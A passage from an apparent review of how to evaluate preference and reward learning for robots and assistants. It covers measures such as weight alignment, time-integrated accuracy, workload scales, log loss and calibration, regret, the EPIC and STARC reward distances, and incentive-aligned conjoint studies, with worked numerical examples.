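Published scores also differ in what they average. Bıyık and colleagues draw 100 sets of weights from the robot's belief, compute the alignment of each with the true weights and report the mean. This lowers the score of a robot that is still unsure. Suppose its belief consists of two candidates, one 30 degrees to each side of the true weights. Each has an alignment of 0.87, so that is the reported score. But the average of the two candidates, which the robot would probably act on, points in the right direction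 and has an alignment of 1.

Computing alignment requires the true weights, which nobody knows for a real person. Wilde and colleagues note that relative reward, the share of the available reward that the robot's plan collects, also requires them. Ellis and colleagues avoid needing the true weights by comparing random draws from the robot's belief with each other. This helps a robot choose its queries, but it can't show whether the belief is right, because a belief concentrated on the wrong weights would get a perfect score.

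Another way to avoid the problem is to compare rankings instead of weights, which requires only the person's own comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. If a person prefers both A and B to C, and the reward function ranks A above C but B below it, the two agree on one pair and disagree on the other, so the coefficient is 0.

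### Learning by the query and by the minute

A learning curve plots one of these measures against the amount of questioning. Curves can cross, so measuring only at the end can miss an early advantage, such as the one the robot gained from explanations in simulations by Merker and colleagues.

Most robotics papers plot results against the number of queries rather than the time users spend answering them, and this choice can change which method looks better. Suppose one method asks simple questions that each take 10 seconds and add 1 percentage point of accuracy, while another asks harder questions that each take 30 seconds and add 2 points. The harder questions are ahead after ten queries, with a gain of 20 points against 10, but the simple ones are ahead after five minutes, with a gain of 30 points against 20.

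Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared vibration patterns and took an average of 12 minutes 43 seconds for 40 comparisons, or 19 seconds each, including replays. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and compared its configurations. They completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or 44 seconds each, more than twice as long per comparison as in the vibration study.

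Researchers must also decide whether to count the time users spend waiting for the system. Li and colleagues subtracted the time GPT-4 took to respond, so their curves stopped before the five-minute mark, and they extended the last value to fill the gap. Subtracting the wait is reasonable in a study of how much people can convey in five minutes, since a faster model would remove the delay. But it also makes a slow system look faster than it is in use, because users still have to wait.

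### Area under the curve

Li and colleagues and Handa and colleagues each reduced the curve to one number, the area beneath it. Li and colleagues used the probability that GPT-4 gave to the user's actual answers, measured every minute. Handa and colleagues used accuracy, the share of test choices predicted correctly, which they updated after every turn of the conversation. They call the result time-integrated delta accuracy:

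$$\text{TIDA}=\int_0^T\big(\text{accuracy}(t)-\text{accuracy}(0)\big)\,dt$$

Two methods may both improve accuracy by 20 percentage points in a five-minute interview but differ in the area under their curves of accuracy gain over time. If one gains all 20 points at minute one and holds them for the remaining four minutes, the area is $20\times4=80$ point-minutes. If the other climbs steadily and reaches 20 points at the end, the area is a triangle of $\tfrac12\times5\times20=50$ point-minutes. Dividing by five minutes gives average gains of 16 and 10 points.

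The measure suits a user who might stop at any moment, because it gives higher scores to methods that are useful early. But it can also favor a method with a worse final result. A third method that climbs steadily to 30 points scores 75, just below the 80 of the method that stopped improving at 20. This ranking depends on the length of the window. If both methods held their gains for another five minutes, the third method would lead by 225 to 180. Someone who answers questions once and then uses the result for a year should care mostly about the final accuracy.

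Subtracting the starting accuracy can also favor a method whose final accuracy is lower. OPEN's Bayesian model starts with an average weight of zero for every feature, so its predictions before the first answer are no better than chance. GPT-4 may already be able to predict, to some extent, which articles people tend to like. If OPEN's model went from 50% to 68% and GPT-4 from 60% to 70%, OPEN's model would have the larger gain but the lower final accuracy. Reporting the starting and final accuracy alongside the area would reveal such cases.

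### What the questions cost

The simplest measure of burden is a rating after each query, such as the ease ratings in the 2019 comparison of information gain and volume removal. These ratings can show how the burden changes from query to query, which an average hides. In *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), simulated users picked "I don't know" more and more often as a robot that chose queries by information gain kept asking questions. As the robot narrows down the possibilities, the options it still needs to tell apart become more alike. Random questions stayed easy throughout, so ease alone doesn't show that a method is good.

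Many researchers measure the workload of a whole session with the NASA Task Load Index. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance, where a low performance score means the person felt successful. Studies use the index so differently that their scores aren't comparable. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* scored it from 0 to 20 and Merker and colleagues from 0 to 100, while Li and colleagues asked only the mental demand question, on a 7-point scale.

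Separate workload scales can be more informative than the total. Merker and colleagues compared answering queries with guiding a robot's arm by hand. Overall workload was 6.8 points lower with queries, but only 2.6 points lower when physical demand was excluded, and neither difference was statistically significant. Queries reduced physical effort, but there is little sign that they reduced mental effort.

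A method can take users longer and still feel less demanding. Besides the pairwise comparisons, participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues filled in a questionnaire about the robot's speed, distance and notifications, and described what they wanted in their own words. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the description 6 minutes 16 seconds, but participants found the description less demanding, both mentally and physically. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the description, but this was due to one person who had just come from the pairwise comparisons exhausted. Without that person, both averages were lower for the description.

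Pairwise comparison scored worst on every scale. A full set would have taken 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped each participant after 30 minutes, with roughly a quarter of the comparisons done. This is evidence against asking people with severe impairments to compare every pair of options, but it is weaker evidence against active learning, which is designed to avoid asking about every pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active methods demand too much of these users, but they didn't test one. They also compared the three methods only on time and workload, so their results don't show which method would have predicted people's preferences best.

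Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A quick answer may mean that the choice was easy or that the person had stopped paying attention, and a slow one may mean confusion or interest. Asking whether people could tell the options apart, as Bıyık and colleagues did, helps separate these cases. If someone answers in two seconds but says the options looked identical, the speed doesn't show that the choice was easy.

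The most serious problem with tiring questions is that people give up. Analysing only those who finish can make a tiring method look better than it is. Suppose 40 people start each of two methods. All 40 finish the less tiring one, and its model predicts 76% of their choices. Only 30 finish the more tiring one, and its model predicts 80% of theirs. If that model would have predicted 60% of choices for the ten who left, its average over everyone who started would be 75%, below the less tiring method's 76%. Paid participants also have a reason to stay that ordinary users lack, so a laboratory study will usually understate how many people would quit.

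### Weighing cost against accuracy

Li and colleagues write the two sides of the problem as a single objective. A good method minimises the average over users of

$$\alpha\,C+\beta\,D$$

where $C$ is the cost to the user, for example in minutes or words typed, and $D$ is how much the model's decisions differ from the user's own. (They call the second term alignment, but since the formula minimises it, it has to measure disagreement.) The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ say how much each side matters, and they can reverse a ranking. The table compares a short interview with a long one, counting cost in minutes and disagreement in percentage points. Lower totals are better.

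| | Minutes | Wrong predictions | Total with α = 1, β = 1 | Total with α = 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interview | 2 | 25% | 27 | 31 |
| Long interview | 6 | 15% | 21 | 33 |

The long interview takes four more minutes and lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points. It is the better choice if the user would spend an extra minute for each 2.5-point reduction. That depends on how often the system will use what it has learned. A 10-point reduction prevents two bad suggestions over 20 film recommendations, which may not be worth four minutes, but it prevents 100 mistakes over 1,000 decisions.

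In their own experiments, Li and colleagues avoided choosing the weights by giving every method five minutes and reporting mental demand separately. The weights don't matter when one method does better on both learning and workload. For instance, the explanations that Merker and colleagues tested improved the robot's learning and lowered people's workload. Otherwise, reporting the two results separately instead of as a combined score lets readers apply their own weights.

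### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A user who can choose when to stop has to judge whether the robot has learned enough, and the robot's questions may give the wrong impression. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative query might show one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot learns the right height from the answer, but the user concludes that it still doesn't understand the stacking.

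Habibian and colleagues therefore model what the user thinks the robot knows. They summarise the robot's knowledge as $z$, the average and the spread of each feature in the behaviour it would currently choose. They then assume that people expect questions to resemble that behaviour:

$$P(Q\mid z)\propto e^{-\lVert(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)-z\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and the spread of the features in the options shown. Suppose the robot is sure that the distance from the stack should be 0, while its estimate of the height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If both options stack the dishes and the heights are 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches the robot's knowledge exactly and the exponent is 0. If the option with height 0.8 instead leaves its dishes at a distance of 1 from the stack, the average and the spread of the distance both rise to 0.5. The exponent is then −0.5, and the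 user should consider a robot that knows how to stack 0.61 times as likely to ask this question as the first one.

Applying Bayes' rule to the last few questions gives the user's presumed belief about the robot, $b_H$. The robot picks the query that maximises

$$I(w;q\mid Q)+\lambda\,b_H(z^*)$$

where $z^*$ is what it really knows and $\lambda$ sets how much revealing this counts. As the robot learns, the information left to gain shrinks, so its questions gradually turn from asking into showing.

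In simulations with 100 users, this robot learned as fast as one that chose questions by information gain alone. A robot that chose questions only to reveal what it knew learned no faster than one that asked at random. The simulated users interpreted the questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the simulations couldn't test whether people read questions this way. An online survey tested this with 50 people. After watching three questions at a time, all chosen only to reveal what the robot knew, they could tell which preferences it was still unsure about.

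Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task from each method. They found the combined questions easier, more focused and more revealing than those chosen for information gain alone. They rated the behaviour learned with each method about the same, although ten people are too few to show that two methods are equally good. The statistical tests treated the ratings as if they came from far more than ten people, so the p-values overstate the evidence for the differences.

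A further study with ten new participants measured when people chose to stop teaching the robot. They could end the dish-stacking lesson after any question, up to a maximum of twelve. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With information gain alone, participants never felt sure of this and answered all twelve. With the combined method, they typically stopped after about six. The two methods' learning curves would look almost the same, but information gain alone took about twice as much of people's time.

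Stopping early helps only if people base the decision on what the robot has learned. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen by information gain alone, participants were unsure whether it had learned anything. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the cup. The comparison leaves out a simpler remedy, in which the robot would choose questions for information gain but occasionally play the movement it would currently make or state what remains uncertain.

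### How people want to be asked

People may also differ in how much questioning they welcome. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied this with software that builds a small app on request, such as a study planner, and places its questions inside it. The software might put a question mark beside an uncertain item or offer alternative layouts for a list. The designs vary in six ways: how finished the app looks, how noticeable a question is, how much it asks at once, how often it returns, how strongly the user is pressed to answer, and which part of the app the question is attached to.

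Twelve people each built three apps. Together they saw 330 such prompts and acted on 42% of them. They responded to 50% of the more noticeable prompts and 37% of the less noticeable ones, and they responded less often to prompts they had already passed over. But response rates were a poor guide to what people valued, and it would have been a mistake to count every ignored prompt as a nuisance. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the prompts they ignored almost exactly as welcome as those they acted on (3.97 against 3.98). Some said that seeing an alternative had confirmed that they liked what they had.

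Kim and colleagues conclude that responses depended more on the person than on the task. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the prompts were, and differences between tasks for 4%. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the comparison favors people because there were 12 of them and only three tasks. Even if the ratings were random, grouping the 36 sessions by person would account for about 31% of the variation, and grouping them by task for about 6%. Better evidence is that people who welcomed the prompts in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third (a correlation of 0.69, $p=0.045$).

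Three of the participants went on to use the software for six or seven sessions each over three to four days. The software built a profile of how each person liked to be asked and adapted to it from the fourth session on. A person's own history was hardly better than everyone's combined history at predicting whether they would respond to a prompt, though for two of the three it was better at predicting how they would feel about the prompt. All three wanted a single profile that they could adjust for particular tasks, rather than a new one for each task. Because only three people took part, and they had volunteered to continue, their results can suggest what to test next but not how most users would react. Neither study included an app without prompts, so the research doesn't show whether the questions led to better apps or were worth the time they took.

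## Measuring how well the learned model predicts choices

The percentage of held-out choices that a model predicts correctly is hard to interpret on its own. Whether 74% is a good score depends on which pairs are in the test, how much people differ from one another, and how consistently the person being modeled chooses. A model with a good score can still make a robot behave badly.

### Choosing the test pairs

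Researchers add test pairs that no learner selected to measure how well the model predicts choices. An active learner's own queries make a poor test set because it picks questions whose answers it can't yet predict. Scoring the finished model on those queries doesn't solve this problem, since the model has already learned from the answers.

Random pairs can still make a misleading test. In the driving and tossing simulations for their Gaussian process method, Bıyık and colleagues generated movements from random control inputs. Most of the cars just edged back and forth, and most of the tossing robots never hit the object. A test on these movements would mainly show whether a model can rank uninteresting behaviour. The researchers therefore used Poisson disk sampling, which rejects any movement whose features are too close to those of a movement already in the set, and tested the models on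 every pair of the remaining movements. The results become noisy if the set is too small, but a set that is too large includes the uninteresting movements again. Random queries can then look as good as active ones or better, because they train the model on the same kind of movements.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of test pairs. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of choices between very different movements and 65% of choices between similar ones. Its accuracy is 89% if four fifths of the test pairs are very different, and 71% if only one fifth are. A published accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers also describe how they chose the pairs.

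### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy, the share of test choices predicted correctly, ignores how sure the model was. Log loss takes this into account by averaging, over the $N$ test choices, the penalty for the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer:

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(\text{answer}_i)$$

A lower log loss is better. A model that gives every option a 50% chance has a log loss of 1 bit, and a model that is always certain and right has a log loss of 0. Bıyık and colleagues report the average log-likelihood, which is log loss with the opposite sign and a different logarithm base.

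Two models can have the same accuracy and very different log losses. In this example, each model predicts ten choices and gets eight right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to its favoured option | 80% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Penalty for each correct prediction | 0.32 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Penalty for each wrong prediction | 2.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Log loss | 0.72 bits | 1.34 bits |

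Model B does worse than a coin toss on log loss because it gave the wrong option a probability near 1 in the two choices it got wrong. This difference between the models matters if an assistant acts without asking whenever the predicted probability of a choice is at least 95%. An assistant using model A would always ask, while one using model B would never ask and would be wrong one time in five.

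Model A is also calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. To check this, researchers group predictions by probability and compare each group's probability with the share of its predictions that were correct. Model B is off by 19 points. This check needs a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80%, chance alone typically moves the share of correct ones by about 13 points. Most user studies would have to pool their participants, which can hide a model that is overconfident about some people and underconfident about others. Calibration also isn't enough, because a model that assigns 50% to every pair is calibrated when the options are in random order, but it doesn't help predict which one a person will choose.

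In a Bradley-Terry model, researchers can correct overconfidence by shrinking all the weights by the same factor, which changes log loss but not accuracy or weight alignment. Log loss is therefore the better check on whether the model has learned how consistently a person answers. An active learner needs an estimate of this consistency to calculate the information gain of its next query.

Some scores reward overconfidence. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 by the average probability it gave to people's actual answers. If a person has an 80% chance of saying "yes", a forecast of 80% averages $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.80. With log loss, the 80% forecast has the best expected score, and the 100% forecast gets an infinite penalty if the person says "no".

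### The population average and the self-consistency ceiling

Random guessing between two options is right 50% of the time, which is often too low a baseline. Without asking a person anything, researchers can predict that they will choose whatever most other people chose. If the more popular option in each test pair gets an average of 66% of the votes, this method scores 66%. A model that scores 74% after an interview has then gained only 8 points from the questions, although it beats random guessing by 24. The comparison is easiest when all participants answer the same test pairs. The gain can be small. In the simulations of CAPE, five questions added only about five points to the score achieved by using the average user's preferences.

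Nor can a model be expected to reach 100%, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate the highest possible score, researchers ask each person some of the questions twice. Suppose that people repeat 82% of their choices. Assume also that for every pair, a person has a fixed favourite and picks it with the same probability $q$, independently each time. The two answers match if the person picks the favourite twice or the other option twice:

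$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.82\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\times0.82-1}}{2}=0.90$$

The best possible predictor always predicts the favourite, so it scores 90%. This is higher than the 82% repeat rate because a prediction has to match only one noisy answer, while the repeat rate compares two. A model at 74% has achieved $(74-50)/(90-50)=60\%$ of the attainable gain over chance. Relative to a population-average baseline of 66%, it has achieved only $(74-66)/(90-66)$, or a third. The same noise prevents average log loss from falling below 0.47 bits.

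The ceiling is lower if some pairs are noisier than others. In the extreme case, people would choose at random on 36% of the pairs and always repeat their choice on the rest. They would still repeat 82% of their choices overall, but the best predictor would be right 82% of the time, and the model's 74% accuracy would be 75% of the attainable gain over chance. A repeat rate of 82% is compatible with any ceiling from 82% to 90%.

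Independence is the more doubtful assumption. The estimated ceiling is too high if a person remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent, and too low if they change their mind between the two answers. The estimate is also imprecise for a single person. With 20 repeated pairs, the repeat rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which corresponds to ceilings from roughly 84% to 95%.

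### The mini-golf study

The mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues tested both prediction and behaviour. Ten people aged 19 to 28 each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The Fetch robot was not given the targets' scores or positions.

Each person answered 50 queries in shuffled order. Three learners got 15 queries each, and the other five queries were random pairs for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each learner, again in shuffled order, and the person rated each one from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The table shows averages with standard errors.

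| Learner | Accuracy on held-out choices | Rating of its best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear model, active queries | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with active queries was significantly better than each of the others on both measures ($p<0.05$). But the accuracy result is based on only 50 answers, five from each of ten people. The best learner predicted 37 of them correctly, and the other two predicted 31 each. All three were tested on the same answers, which makes the comparison more reliable than it would be with separate samples. However, random guessing would get 31 or more right about 6% of the time, so the test is only weak evidence that the two weaker learners had learned anything. The 50 queries also included no repeats to show how consistently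 people answered, so it is unclear how close 0.74 was to the highest accuracy that consistency would allow.

The two weaker learners were equally accurate but behaved differently. The linear model could only give its highest value to a shot near the edge of the robot's reach, which pleased people only if their favourite target was there. A Gaussian process can peak anywhere, even when it has learned little from random queries. With ten people, chance could explain part of the gap between 3.4 and 5.1, but a gap in this direction would be expected from the shapes of the two models.

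Prediction and behaviour are separate tests because accuracy depends on the whole ranking, while the robot's behaviour depends only on which option comes first. For example, ten possible shots form 45 pairs. A model that puts the worst shot first and the other nine in the correct order gets only the 9 pairs with the worst shot wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, but the robot plays the worst shot. If another model ranks the best shot first and orders the rest at random, the robot plays the best shot even though the model's accuracy is only about 60%, from the 9 pairs with the best shot and about half of the other 36.

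### Regret and normalised reward

Regret measures how much the user loses when the robot acts on the learned model:

$$\text{regret}=R(x^*)-R(\hat x)$$

Here $R$ is the user's true reward function, $x^*$ is the best option under $R$, and $\hat x$ is the option the learned model ranks highest. If the user's favourite target is worth 9 and the robot aims for one worth 7, the regret is 2.

In simulation, where the true reward is known, the method with the lowest regret may not be the one that predicts choices most accurately. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, tested a variant of their method that always includes the movement it currently considers best in the query. It therefore asks few questions about clearly bad movements, and it predicted held-out choices poorly. Yet across 200 queries, it had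 the lowest regret throughout in a swimming task with ten features, and the lowest at first in a driving task. The original method eventually overtook it in the driving task, probably because the variant sometimes neglected the region with the best movement. The variant also took only 0.12 seconds to choose a query, compared with more than 80 seconds for the original.

Regret is in the units of the user's reward function, so it doubles if all the weights double. Normalised reward avoids this by placing the robot's choice on a scale from a reference option $x_0$ to the best one:

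$$\text{normalised reward}=\frac{R(\hat x)-R(x_0)}{R(x^*)-R(x_0)}$$

The normalised reward depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is the worst target, worth 2, the robot that aims for the target worth 7 scores $5/7=0.71$. If it is the average target, worth 5.5, the same robot scores $1.5/3.5=0.43$. Two papers that use different references can therefore report different normalised rewards for equally good behaviour.

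Like weight alignment, both measures require the true reward function, so studies with real people usually use ratings of the robot's behaviour instead. Both measures and the ratings also depend on how well the robot plans, so a poor result may mean that the robot learned the right reward function but failed to find the right movement.

A good result can be misleading too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three outcomes, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the robot has learned that B is the worst. As long as A is available, the robot chooses it and has no regret. If A becomes impossible, the robot chooses C. Testing its behaviour in the original setting could not have revealed the mistake, but a single held-out choice between B and C probably would have.

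### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the learned reward function with the true one directly, without planning any behaviour. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work, because very different numbers can describe the same preferences. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best. Some rewards added at each step don't change it either. A robot might earn an extra point for each metre it moves towards the kitchen and lose one for each metre it moves away. These points add up to the same total on every route between the same two places, so they don't affect which route is best. Researchers call such additions potential shaping.

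Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes both differences. It starts by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,\big(m(s')-\bar m\big)$$

In this formula, the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ says how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. The term $m(s)$ is the average reward for a step from $s$ when the action and the next state are random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Together, these averages cancel out any potential shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a broad collection of steps, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

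$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Like weight alignment, correlation ignores scale. For two linear reward functions whose features vary independently and equally across the options, the correlation of their rewards equals their weight alignment. In that case, an alignment of 0.94 would correspond to a distance of 0.17. If speed and clearance tend to go together, correlation and alignment differ, and correlation better reflects how similarly the two functions rate the options in the collection.

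A small EPIC distance limits the regret of a robot that acts optimally on the learned reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true rewards. $K$ says how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that optimal behaviour would involve. Even with perfect coverage and $\gamma=0.99$, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 times the size of the rewards. With 100 states, four actions and equal coverage of every conceivable step, $K$ can be as high as 40,000. The bound shows that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it says little about a robot with a moderately accurate reward function.

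EPIC can be computed without knowing how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, but it requires the true reward function. Where evaluating that function is impractical, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true function, a learned function within 0.10 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true one, but it is hard to establish that the substitute is that close. They also suggest comparing models learned by different methods, because a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct. That works only if the methods make different mistakes. Models that all lack a feature for noise could be very similar and all be wrong.

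*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Gleave, later criticised EPIC's guarantee. The guarantee covers only robots that act optimally, and real ones often don't. *STARC* defines worst-case regret over every pair of behaviours, and EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. The paper's own family of distances gives both, so a large distance means that worst-case regret is high and a small one means that it is low. However, these distances require knowing how the environment responds to the robot's actions. For example, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either only if the coin is fair. Gleave and colleagues had already explained why no distance could provide a lower bound for every environment. If the robot's actions make no difference, all behaviour is equally good, however wrong the reward function is.

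The table sets out what researchers must have to use each measure.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The person's answers to held-out pairs |
| Log loss and calibration | The same answers, and predictions in the form of probabilities |
| Rating of behaviour | A robot that can act on the model, and a person who can judge the result |
| Regret and normalised reward | The true reward function and the best available option |
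| EPIC | The true reward function or a close substitute, and a coverage distribution |
| STARC | The true reward function, and how the surroundings respond to actions |

In studies of real people's own preferences, usually only the measures in the first three rows are available. Market researchers can also offer people a product and see whether they buy it.

### Adaptive questions and real laptop bags

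Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, proposed and tested an active version of conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to estimate how much people value each product feature. Each answer rules out some combinations of these values, and the algorithm picks the next question to cut the remaining region across its longest dimension. This is the same idea as volume removal. The estimate is a point near the centre of the remaining region.

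*Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* (Dahan, Hauser and colleagues, 2002), an earlier write-up of the test, describes its design. The product was a laptop bag not yet on sale, with nine optional features, such as a phone holder, and a price between \$70 and \$100. The researchers randomly assigned over 300 people to the new method, a fixed questionnaire, or Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), the commercial standard at the time. Everybody answered 16 questions about how strongly they preferred one bag to another, then four held-out questions of the same kind. After an unrelated task meant to clear their memory, they received \$100 to spend on one of five bags and kept the change.

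The new method predicted both the held-out answers and the purchases more accurately than the other two. That it did best on both tests is reassuring for studies that can't offer real purchases. The study's design gave ACA some advantages, because ACA asked people directly how important each feature was, and the bag's features were easy to judge separately. The fixed questionnaire was at a disadvantage because its standard statistical method had to estimate ten features from 16 answers, so Dahan and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the values. Mixtures of the three methods predicted even better, but the researchers put these together after seeing the data, so they would need a new test.

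Predicting which bag a person buys is a demanding test, but it gives only one right or wrong result per person, whereas the four held-out questions can show partial success. In a group of 100 people, a hit rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Random guessing among five bags would have a hit rate of 20%.

### Answers with consequences

Answers to the questions about laptop bags had no consequences, although the purchase did. People have little reason to think hard about hypothetical questions. According to *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024), they typically rush, rely on shortcuts and overstate what they would pay.

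Held-out choices that are also hypothetical can't reveal a gap between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose. Someone who sees themselves as a healthy eater may pick the steamed fish on every questionnaire but order the fried duck at dinner. Their answers are consistent, so the self-consistency ceiling is high, and a model can predict those answers almost perfectly while being wrong about what they eat.

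Ding and colleagues (2005), in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis*, ran their experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. One group answered ordinary hypothetical questions about dinner specials. For the other group, the researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out. Since any choice could be the one carried out, people had a reason to treat each as a real order. The models then predicted which of 20 dinners each person would choose, if any. They were right for 26% of people in the hypothetical group and 48% in the other group. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

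With about 27 people per group, the difference is roughly 7 versus 13 correct predictions, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also collected the results of later experiments. The table shows some of them, with "none" counted as an option where people could decline.

| Product | People per group | Options | Random guessing | Hypothetical answers | Answers with consequences |
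|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dinner | 27 | 21 | 5% | 26% | 48% |
| Snacks | 30 | 31 | 3% | 13% | 18% |
| iPod shuffle | 25 | 17 | 6% | 21% | 34% |
| iPod nano | 59 | 17 | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| Weekend trip | 43 | 9 | 11% | 24% | 41% |
| Film streaming | 35 | 2 | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Film streaming | 33 | 3 | 33% | 90% | 89% |

Each row is unreliable on its own because the groups are small, but nearly all the rows show the same pattern. The last row is an exception, and its high scores may not mean that the model learned much about individuals. If almost everyone chose the same streaming offer, a prediction based on the population average would have done about as well.

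The timing of the test also matters. In a 2009 experiment by Ding and other colleagues with about 53 people per group, consequences raised the hit rate for a choice among ten cruises from 30% to 39% during the interview and from 24% to 35% two weeks later. For camcorders, they raised it from 29% to 35% during the interview but made no difference two weeks later, when both groups scored 32%.

To carry out a randomly selected choice, the researcher must stock every product in the questionnaire. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a method that needs only one version of the product, and this method produced the two iPod results in the table. The analyst uses a person's answers to infer what they would pay for the one real package and then draws a price at random. If the price is below the inferred value, the person buys at that price. Otherwise they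 keep their money. Suppose the package is worth \$60 to somebody. If their answers imply \$80, they may have to buy it for \$70 and lose \$10. If their answers imply \$40, they may miss the chance to buy it for \$50. Since their answers affect whether they buy but not the price, it is in their interest to answer truthfully. The researcher needs to carry this out for only a few people. In the iPod experiments, each participant had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected, worth \$5 or \$6.40 on average, and the hit rates still rose.

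Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues tested whether consequences and adaptive questions work better together, in two laboratory and two online experiments with products ranging from pizza menus to fitness trackers. In their adaptive interview, participants put together their ideal product, said which similar products they would consider buying, and then chose among those in a knockout tournament. Adaptive questions without consequences predicted real choices about as well as fixed questions with consequences, and combining adaptive questions with consequences predicted them best. The combination also took the longest, but participants rated it highest.

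The two improvements seemed to work differently. Consequences made people think longer but did not necessarily make their preferences more consistent, while adaptive questions made the interview more enjoyable. The adaptive interview also used different tasks from the fixed one, so the experiments can't show how much of its advantage came from adapting to earlier answers. The fixed questionnaires also overestimated the highest price people would pay, so a company that used them to set a price could rank its products correctly and still charge too much.

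## Unstable preferences and wrong models of how people answer

People change their answers because they made a mistake, because the questions helped them form a preference, because they changed their minds, or because they had no preference and picked something anyway. Most learning algorithms treat a changed answer as a mistake. The self-consistency ceiling also assumes that each person has a fixed favourite and sometimes fails to choose it. The right response to a changed answer depends on its cause, because more queries average out mistakes but can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist.

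### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can help separate random slips from changed preferences by showing each person the same pair several times in one session and again in later sessions. As in the example of the self-consistency ceiling, a person who picks a fixed favourite 90% of the time gives matching answers 82% of the time, whether the answers are minutes or days apart. Another person slips just as often but also reverses their preference on a fifth of the pairs between sessions. Their answers still agree 82% of the time within a session, but only 69% of the time between sessions, because $0.8\times0.82+0.2\times0.18=0.69$.

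Someone with no view of the options agrees with themselves half the time in both comparisons, and so does someone who has thought about the options and likes them equally. Researchers can tell these two people apart by improving one of the options. The person who liked them equally should now start choosing the improved one, while the person with no view will go on answering at random.

To test whether the questions shaped a preference, researchers have to randomly assign people to different questions or wordings and then give everyone the same held-out choices, since repetition alone can't show this. If the groups choose differently, the questions influenced them. One group should skip the questions altogether. GATE's check for shifted judgements had no such group.

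| Cause | Agreement within a session | Agreement between sessions | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 82% | 82% | More slips when the options are close |
| Change of mind | 82% | 69% | The new answer lasts |
| Preference formed during the questioning | Rises as the questions go on | Rises over the sessions | Groups with different questions end up with different favourites |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | Improving one option makes no difference |

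### Preferences that depend on the question

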